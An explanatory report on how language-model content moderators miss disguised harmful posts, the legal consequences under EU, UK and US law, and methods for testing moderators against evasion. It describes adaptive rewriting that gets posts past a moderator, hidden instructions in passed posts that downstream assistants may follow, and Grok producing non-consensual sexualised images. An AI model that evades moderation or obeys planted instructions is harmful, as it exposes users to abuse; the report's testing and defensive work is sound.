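Researchers have measured how often models miss disguised content, but claims about how a "safe" verdict affects an operator's behaviour rest on argument. Meta's plan to have language models take over up to 90% of review requests for some types of content shows that a large operator is willing to rely on them, but it doesn't show how many disguised posts go unchecked as a result. Another plausible but undocumented risk is that an operator will train its next model on passed posts as examples of safe content, which would teach the new model the old one's mistakes.

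### What other software does with a passed post

A platform's search engine and recommendation system choose from the posts that moderation has left up. If they treat all of these posts alike, they can show a missed post to far more people than its author could reach alone. Suppose 399 of the 400 disguised posts get 50 views each and the platform recommends the other one to 100,000 people. That post accounts for 83% of the views but only one of the 400 misses. An operator that counts only missed posts, and not their views, could overlook most of the exposure.

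A moderator decides whether a post breaks the platform's rules, but the developer of an AI assistant that later reads the post may take a pass to mean that the text is safe for a model to process. A post about gardening can break no rule and still carry hidden instructions. Tests have shown that detectors can miss hidden text, and separately that some small models follow instructions planted in web pages. Connecting these findings requires assuming that the developer drops other precautions because a moderator has passed the text, which neither test measured.

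### One disguise, used many times

Many services can run the same moderator model. Developers including OpenAI and Willner's company, Zentropi, have released models that anyone can download. This helps small platforms, which could hardly build anything as good themselves. But every service that uses a model has the same weakness until the developer fixes it, though one fix can work for all of them.

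Suppose ten services each use a different moderator, and a disguise has an independent 50% chance of getting past each one. The chance that it gets past all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same model with the same policy and settings, the chance is 50%. The average evasion rate is the same in both cases, but a disguise that gets past the shared model gets past all ten services.

Real services fall between these extremes because their policies and thresholds differ. The closest measurement comes from the rewriting tests, where about half of the rewrites made against one developer's model also got past another developer's. Services that share a model would presumably fail together more often, but the experiment did not compare services. How much this matters also depends on how many platforms use the same model, which is hard for outsiders to find out.

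If the moderator is a freely downloadable model, someone can also test ways of disguising harmful content on a private copy, without first having to train an imitation of the moderator.

Even without a copy of the moderator, a persistent user can learn from each verdict. The rewriting tests measured how much this feedback helps software. But it is unknown how many people would keep trying on a real platform, so it is unclear how quickly the disguised share would grow from 5% to 20%.

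### What a stricter setting costs

Making the moderator stricter so that it misses less can also make it flag more harmless posts. In the image test that supplied the 1.5% figure, a prompt asking the model to look more carefully raised the false alarm rate to 4.2%. On the example platform, the same increase would flag another 26,730 harmless posts every day.

Even if the stricter setting caught all 400 disguised posts that had been getting through, the platform would wrongly flag 67 more harmless posts for each one. The image test suggests a much worse ratio, because the careful prompt reduced evasion by only 7.2 percentage points. On this platform, that would mean catching 36 more disguised posts, with about 740 false alarms for each. Results for images may not carry over to text, but disguised harm is so rare that the tradeoff is poor under most plausible figures.

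If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each of the 26,730 posts, the platform needs another 223 hours of review a day. If software removes the posts automatically, those errors harm the people who wrote the posts.

Those people are not a random sample of users. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen show that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without a denominator, but it probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted were nonviolent, not that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. It also describes older software, so it isn't evidence about language models.

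In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), York and McSherry of EFF warn about losses that error rates don't measure. They quote Human Rights Watch, which observed in a report on extremist content that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. They also cite a 2025 joint declaration in which free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

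A wrongful removal can become a political problem within days. In October 2026, Meta's systems took down accounts of No Kings, a US movement opposed to some of President Trump's policies, as it prepared for nationwide protests. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour had triggered the action by mistake. A Democratic senator called for the matter to be added to a list of investigations for January. If Meta's explanation is right, no model misjudged a post, so the case shows the political risk of automated over-removal in general.

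The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, said that Meta should have included the accounts in a programme that adds human review for prominent users. The Board also warned that removing political content before an election could have a chilling effect on participation, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*. Tests can measure how many harmless posts a moderator flags but not how many people decide not to post, so the chilling effect remains a reasonable but unproven argument.

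### The EU Digital Services Act

In the EU, missing an illegal post doesn't by itself make a platform liable for it. The Digital Services Act contains both immunities and obligations, as Keller and Barata note in their summary, and a missed post affects the two differently.

Under Article 6 of the text from the Council of the European Union, a service that stores users' posts isn't liable for them as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps this immunity only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor everything users post. Under Article 7, a platform doesn't lose its immunity merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, if it does so diligently and in good faith.

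On a plain reading of Articles 6 to 8, a platform whose moderator reads a coded drug advert and approves it should be no worse off than one that never checked. The platform is at greater risk if the moderator flags content, such as a threat, and another part of the system leaves it up. The articles don't settle whether a model's verdict counts as the platform's knowledge, but a claimant could argue that it does in that case.

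Reports from users matter even more, because under Article 16 a report gives the platform knowledge of a post if a diligent provider could tell from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that the post is illegal. When a post is coded, the user's explanation may reveal the meaning that the post hides. Suppose a user reports the drug advert and explains the code, but the platform only runs the post through the same moderator, which passes it again. The platform then has two "safe" verdicts on record but may have lost its immunity. Even then, it would be liable only if another law makes it responsible for the content.

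The Act's other duties apply whether or not a platform is liable for any particular post. One of its recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, describes them as independent of liability. Several deal directly with automated moderation:

- A platform must explain in its terms how it uses algorithms and human review, and apply its rules with regard for freedom of expression.
- It must publish a yearly report that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools.
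- When it restricts a post, it must normally give the author specific reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision.
- Complaints must go to a process that qualified staff supervise. Software alone can't decide them.

Small companies are generally exempt from the second and fourth of these duties.

Article 15's reporting duty doesn't expressly require a separate accuracy figure for disguised posts, so the platform in the example could report only its overall accuracy of 98.4%. The duty to give reasons limits how much an operator can keep from persistent users, but it has an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers many spammers.

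People can use the complaints procedure to challenge a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported, as well as a decision to remove a post. This gives at least some missed posts a second review, but it doesn't help with coded posts that nobody reports.

Very large platforms must also assess their risks at least once a year, including the effects of moderation systems and of deliberate manipulation by users. They need another assessment before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on these risks, which could include replacing reviewers with a language model on a large scale. They then have to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. One missed post wouldn't breach these duties, but a platform that knew its moderator failed on disguised content and never investigated would be much more exposed.

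### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires more active prevention. Section 10 requires services where users share content to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority illegal content", meaning content that amounts to certain offences listed in the Act. They must also run systems designed to minimise how long such content stays up, and swiftly take down any illegal content once they know about it.

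One missed post is not automatically a breach, because the Act requires only what is "proportionate". That depends in particular on the service's own risk assessment and the provider's size and capacity. The *annex 2 legal framework* from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, describes the duties as identifying, mitigating and managing risks, which is a standard for the whole system.

A pattern of misses is harder to defend than a single miss. Suppose a large platform notes in its risk assessment that dealers use emoji to sell drugs, and finds in its own tests that its moderator misses 80% of such posts. The platform would find it difficult to argue that doing nothing was proportionate. A small forum with the same moderator and no history of drug sales would have a better case.

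The Act also requires a service to describe in its terms any proactive technology it uses to meet these duties, including what kind it is, when the service uses it and how it works. It imposes separate duties on complaints procedures, freedom of expression and privacy, so an operator can't safely reduce its legal risk by removing everything doubtful. The codes of practice on illegal content came into force on 17 March 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). Rules on how to calculate a provider's worldwide revenue when setting fines followed on 8 October.

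### Section 230 in the United States

US federal law requires far less of platforms. According to PolicyRisk's summary, Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the United States Code Service) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. It also blocks civil lawsuits over a service's good-faith decision to remove or filter material it finds objectionable.

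Neither protection depends on how well a moderator works. A platform doesn't become the publisher of a threat because its moderator missed it. A platform whose overcautious model removes harmless posts is usually protected too, if it acted in good faith. Section 230 doesn't require platforms to publish error rates or have people decide appeals.

The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property claims. It also applies to content from other people, so it may not cover what a company's own AI produces. If a downstream model writes a defamatory summary of a missed post, the company would have a harder time arguing that somebody else wrote the words. The law also might not protect a company that made false promises to customers about how much harmful content its moderator catches. For most missed posts, though, losing users and advertisers is a bigger risk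 to an American platform than losing in court.

### Disagreements over how far to rely on models

Willner argues that technical difficulty no longer excuses platforms that leave clear harms unchecked. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which let people generate large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. He thinks a platform that doesn't prevent this kind of abuse today has decided not to. His company sells moderation tools, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but he has made the filter and the model behind it public for others to test.

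His example is stronger evidence about plain abuse than about disguised abuse. The filter is meant to cover some coded language, but Willner says the people making these requests were hardly trying to hide them. He also acknowledges that evaluation is difficult, vague policies remain a problem and performance across languages is hard to confirm. Still, his argument could matter under the UK Act. If a good filter for a clearly defined harm runs on one consumer graphics card, even a small provider will struggle to argue that using it is disproportionate.

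EFF accepts that automated moderation is permanent and that it can spare people from reviewing horrific material. It wants companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it regularly for bias and let human moderators decide appeals. It also wants automation to assist human moderators without replacing them, and asks lawmakers not to effectively require automated moderation. The UK duty to prevent people from encountering illegal content arguably comes close to requiring it for any service too large to check by hand.

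Willner and EFF mostly answer different questions, so both could be right. A model may be good enough to catch a well-defined harm while its operator still owes users an explanation and an appeal. They differ more on who should interpret context. Willner would put as much of the judgement as possible into a written policy that a model applies, whereas EFF wants people to handle sensitive cases. Disguised content is a problem for both approaches because the model may not recover the message and the post may never reach a human reviewer. Appeals mainly correct false alarms, since whoever wrote a missed post has no reason to complain.

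The Oversight Board has taken a position between the two. Soon after Meta announced its wider use of language models in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad and colleagues) responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They said the approach could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to hold regular audits based on actual performance and to publish its test results, including those from tests in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

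On 1 October, the Board invited public comments for a wider study, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when systems should pass a case to a person, and how companies should test and audit them. It will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. This could give the Board evidence that outside researchers lack, although confidentiality may limit what it can publish.

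In its response, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is mainly concerned that models will miss hate whose meaning depends on context. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust, in which an everyday emoji stands for Jews because its name sounds similar. CyberWell also warns that people use jokes and disclaimers to make hate look harmless, and that hate can appear in usernames or audio as well as in posts. It wants platforms to enforce their rules equally against accounts with large followings. These examples show what a moderator faces, but they don't measure how often language models fail.

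CyberWell and EFF are worried about opposite errors, and a single threshold can't satisfy both. They would need to know how many harmful posts a stricter setting catches and how many harmless ones it removes, in each language and for each kind of disguise. Meta doesn't publish figures that would settle this. In its 20 October statement on the election errors, the Board complained that Meta reports totals, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but no public measures that adequately show how well its enforcement works. The Board had apparently not published the report from its consultation by early December 2026.

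## How to test whether a moderation system withstands disguised content

Functional tests can show an operator what its moderator gets wrong, which an overall accuracy score can't. Each test uses a small group of cases to check a single ability, such as catching a threat with missing letters or leaving up a post that quotes hate to condemn it. The method comes from software engineering, where testers give a program prepared inputs and check its outputs without examining the code. It therefore also works on commercial moderators whose design is secret.

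### HateCheck and its successors

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) brought functional testing to hate speech detection with *HateCheck*. They listed 59 abilities worth testing, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, leaving out those that depended on context beyond a single post and those where people disagreed about the right answer, as they often do about jokes.

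Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements. The other 11 contain harmless statements that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "love" in place of "hate". Five annotators judged each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the case and every other case built from the same template. This left 3,728 cases.

All four models tested relied too heavily on particular words. Perspective, the best of them, classified 90% of the hateful statements correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones. It allowed just 4% of harmless statements that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that nobody in a group deserves to die. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, allowed 96% of those, but only because it allowed nearly everything and caught just 9% of the hateful statements.

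Five of the tests alter the spelling. Perspective caught 99% of plain expressions of hatred, 74% of hateful statements with spaces between letters and 68% of those with digits in place of letters. The sentences differ from test to test, so these figures only suggest how much the spelling mattered. All five contain only hateful statements, so they don't measure false alarms on harmless text with altered spelling.

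Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They recommend using HateCheck to supplement tests on real posts.

Later versions extended the method to other languages and formats. HatemojiCheck added emoji in 2021. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin. It contains 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *SEAHateCheck* (2026) added Southeast Asian languages for which developers have little training text, and *FBHM* (2026) applied functional testing to hateful memes.

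### Choosing the reader and the posts

A tester should first decide who the disguised messages are for, such as people who know a code, strangers or a downstream model. A useful test plan describes this audience specifically, for example as "adult Polish speakers who use the platform every week and have not been told the code".

People from that group should then read the disguised posts, without first seeing the plain versions, and write down what they think each one means. The tester can apply HateCheck's rule here too, by assigning five readers to each post and requiring at least four to recover the meaning. The tester should report how many posts failed this check, since a post that most of its intended readers can't understand is a smaller threat. For hidden text, the tester should instead check whether the downstream model recovers the message.

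Each post that passes the check goes into the test alongside its plain version. The test also needs harmless posts that use the same emoji, scripts and slang. For example, if a coded drug advert contains a cactus emoji, the harmless set should include posts in which gardeners use it to mention their cacti, and if a threat mixes alphabets, the set should include a birthday greeting in the same lettering. Wang and colleagues caution against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, because people also use mixed scripts, dialect and creative typography for innocent reasons.

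A test that leaves out harmless requests with altered text can miss many of a guard model's false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its model wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 ordinary harmless requests (1.6%) in a Russian test. When the developers altered the text of harmless requests, the model flagged 500 of 3,599 (13.9%).

### Running the test

The tester should submit every plain post at least twice, because some models changed several per cent of their verdicts on identical text in the repeated-input checks described earlier.

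It also helps to record what the moderator read, what message it recovered and how it judged that message, as SinoGlyphBench does. With images, this separates failures to see the words from failures to understand them, a distinction Li and colleagues built into SmuggleBench. But asking a model to copy out and interpret a post may change its verdict, so the main evasion rate should come from the operator's actual prompt. A separate run with the longer prompt can then help diagnose the failures.

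The report on an adaptive round should state how many attempts were allowed, the evasion rate after each one, what feedback the rewriter received, and which person or model did the rewriting. Jian and colleagues measured evasion rates from 12% to 73% against the same moderator, depending on the rewriting model. The tester should count the rewriting model's refusals separately from rewrites that the moderator blocks.

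### Testing the whole pipeline

A moderation system can miss most disguised content even when its language model does well on its own. Suppose a tester submits 100 disguised threats to a platform. A small classifier labels 60 of them harmless and forwards the other 40 to the language model, which flags 30. Human reviewers then remove 24 of those. The language model caught 75% of the threats it received, but the platform removed only 24% of all the threats submitted.

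To find such problems, the tester has to submit posts where users do and log the result at every stage. The tester can use test accounts to keep the posts out of public view, as the researchers who audited Twitch did with their own streams. Reviewers shouldn't know which posts are tests, because they may take more care than usual with those.

The tester should run the same posts with and without text cleaning, and include Persian words and family emoji that need their invisible characters.

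Rechecking past decisions is useful but can't replace planted posts. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, written for software that matches known intimate images, describes reassessing a sample of detected content, including automated and human decisions. Such a sample can reveal false alarms and reviewers' mistakes, but not disguised posts that the system never detected.

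### Keeping some disguises out of training

To find out how a moderator handles new disguises, developers should keep whole kinds of disguise out of training. Holding back random examples isn't enough, because the model will have learned from others just like them.

The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro found by accident that a small mismatch between training and test data can matter a lot. They had trained their guard model on text that imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout, but the test version replaced six letters differently, and the model missed 67.5% of the harmful requests written that way. After they made the two versions match and changed the mix of disguised training examples, the new model missed 12.5%. They note that the two models also differed in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the matching alone.

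The two figures also differ in what they measure, since the model hadn't encountered the variation behind the 67.5% but had been trained on the disguise behind the 12.5%. A buyer who hears only the second figure could easily expect too much, because even the improved model missed 30.7% of harmful requests after an informal rewriting that the developers had kept out of training.

Buyers often can't find out what a commercial moderation model was trained on, but they can test it on new disguises they write after its release. The model's original training can't have included these.

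### Retesting after a change

An operator should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, policy, cleaning rules or thresholds. Regular tests are also worthwhile because a hosted model can change without any action by the operator. A fixed set of posts allows a fair comparison with the previous version, and a second set with recent slang and emoji codes shows whether the system detects newer disguises.

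With the fixed set, the operator should count changes in both directions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 disguised harmful posts, an updated system misses 30 that the old version caught and catches 12 that the old version missed. The miss rate has risen by only 1.8 percentage points, but random changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

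### How many posts are enough?

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a moderator catches all n posts in a test, the highest true miss rate p that fits this result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A moderator that misses 2.95% of disguised harmful posts would still get a perfect score on one 100-post test in 20. For a test of another size, the miss rate that gives the same chance of a perfect score is about 3 divided by the number of posts.

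To show that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

posts without a single miss. Allowing for even one miss makes the test much larger.

| Highest miss rate allowed | Posts needed with no misses | Posts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose the number of posts in advance. If they keep adding posts after a miss until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence will be too high.

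These numbers assume that the posts are independent. Suppose a tester makes 30 disguised versions of each of 100 messages, and the moderator catches all 3,000. If it understands one version of a message, it will probably understand others, so the test contains less information than 3,000 separate messages would. A standard approximation divides the number of posts by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of versions of each message and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 posts are worth about 441 independent ones, and the highest plausible miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. A test with no misses provides no data for estimating the correlation, so the tester has to assume a value or use more messages.

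Most of the moderators described here miss far more than 0.1% of disguised content. For them, a larger sample mainly makes the estimate more precise. If a moderator misses 30 of 100 disguised posts, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 22% to 40%. If it misses 300 of 1,000, the range narrows to 27% to 33%.

Each rate the operator wants to report separately needs its own sample. In about 600,000 queries to image-moderation services, Alecci and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between kinds of harm, which is a good reason to report a separate rate for each kind. But showing a miss rate below 0.1% for each combination of five kinds of harm and four kinds of disguise would take 20 samples, or almost 60,000 posts. Most operators would do better to test only the few combinations that matter most to them.

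The test also needs a large sample of harmless posts. A moderator that flags none of 300 harmless posts could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the platform imagined earlier, with 990,000 harmless posts a day, that would mean 9,900 wrong flags a day.

### When the lower evasion rate is the worse result

The following results are invented. Two systems have each judged the same 4,000 posts, 1,000 in each group.

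| Group of posts | Error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | missed | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful, disguised | missed | 20% | 35% |
| Harmless, plain | flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless, in the same unusual writing | flagged | 40% | 4% |

System A has the lower evasion rate, 20% against 35%. Suppose the platform receives a million posts a day, including 9,500 plain harmful posts, 500 disguised harmful ones and 20,000 harmless ones written in unusual ways.

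| Errors a day | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts missed | 1,050 | 1,125 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 17,700 | 10,500 |

System A catches 75 more harmful posts a day and wrongly flags 7,200 more harmless ones, or 96 extra false alarms for each extra catch. At 30 seconds per post, reviewing those false alarms would take 60 hours of work a day. System A is the worse choice for this platform unless one miss does more damage than 96 false alarms. That could be true if the posts are credible threats to life and people check every flag before the platform acts.

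A tester who picked harmless posts at random could easily overlook the problem. The overall false-alarm rates would be 1.8% for System A and 1.1% for System B, a difference many buyers would accept. But one system would flag 40% of the harmless posts by people who write in unusual ways, while the other would flag 4%.

### What regulators ask for

The UK has minimum standards for some moderation technology, but they cover only terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to detect such content, and technology must meet the standards to be accredited. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September 2026.

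Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (May 2026) sets out an audit of the developer's evidence. Assessors give 5 points for comprehensive evidence on a question, 1 for limited and none for inadequate evidence. A technology needs at least 80% of the available points on performance metrics, 40% on every other objective and 60% on each of four broader principles. One objective requires the technology to respond effectively to a wide range of adversarial attacks, which the draft defines as manipulating input to deceive the technology.

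The draft sets no maximum evasion rate, and a developer could meet the minimum score for its objective on attacks with no points for the results of simulated attacks. Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives three sample questions for that objective, which cover measures against circumvention, adaptation to new alterations and the results of simulated attacks. A developer that scored 5, 1 and 0 on them would have 6 points out of 15, exactly the 40% it needs. It would still have to reach 60% on robustness as a whole, and Ofcom may ask different questions in practice.

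Other sample questions are closer to the procedure described above. They call for comparing the technology's decisions with expert human judgement, analysing errors by language and type of content, and testing updates before release. The false-alarm rate is mandatory, but the miss rate appears only in a list of other relevant measures. A buyer should therefore ask for the evasion rate even if a product is accredited.

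In an earlier consultation, Ofcom's *Annexes 11-14* proposed measures for independent testing. Ofcom has rejected mandatory tests for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit can examine how a developer responds to new threats, which a single test can't. But an audit doesn't give buyers comparable evasion rates, because each developer may choose different posts and disguises.

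Some organisations wanted testing to continue after accreditation. In Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses*, X called for continuous evaluation, including of performance on its own service, and the UK's National Crime Agency stressed the need to adapt as offenders change their methods.

Good tests are becoming more important as regulators encourage more automated detection. In November, Ofcom recommended in *Additional Safety Measures* (2026) that certain providers use proactive detection technology, mainly to protect children. Yet many services had given little detail in their risk assessments on how they test their moderation, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

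Platforms in the EU had to publish their first transparency reports in a common format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). A common format makes the reports easier to compare but doesn't add missing measurements. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that platforms should publish recall, the share of harmful posts they catch, and precision, the share of their flags that are correct. Experts commissioned by Facebook made the same request in 2019. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally.

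The EU's risk assessments and audits don't fill this gap because they don't address whether companies are keeping users safe (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### Sharing results without sharing disguises

Other researchers need enough detail to check a test, but a file of successful disguises could help people evade moderation. Röttger and colleagues published all their cases openly, which was reasonable because most are short, simple statements that would teach an evader little. Publishing even harmless test data may inflate later scores, because developers may train on it, deliberately or not.

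Testers can publish their method, the number of posts, the error rates and harmless examples, and keep the disguised harmful posts in a gated dataset. To get access, researchers must identify themselves, explain their purpose and agree not to pass the data on. This deters casual misuse, but one careless or dishonest recipient can leak the whole dataset. Strict conditions can also exclude small platforms and independent researchers who have good reasons to use the data.

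Publishing software that recreates the dataset may be no safer than publishing the dataset itself, because a script that disguises the test posts could also disguise new ones. Wang and colleagues say that where a licence prevents them from redistributing the original texts, they will release descriptive data or construction scripts and have users obtain the texts from their official sources. They acknowledge that the scripts could be misused this way and recommend responsible release.

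Alternatively, a trusted organisation could keep the posts and run the tests itself. Developers would submit their models and receive only the scores. If a model runs on its developer's computers, however, the organisation has to send the test posts there, so it would need the developer to agree not to train on them. It should also replace some of the posts regularly.

Some material is illegal for most people to possess. In its sample questions, Ofcom tells developers who can't view such material to ask its provider for information about it or a summary.

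Advance disclosure gives the affected company time to act before the results become public. The researcher sends the company the working examples and agrees with it on a publication date, as security researchers do with software flaws, for which 90 days is a common limit. If several services use the same model, the researcher should tell its developer first. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication indefinitely while its users remain at risk. If the model needs retraining, the weakness may take longer to fix than an ordinary software flaw, so the researcher may have to publish the error rates on time but hold back the examples for longer. There is less reason to withhold a code that is already common among the people who misuse it, because secrecy then mostly keeps other moderators from learning about it.
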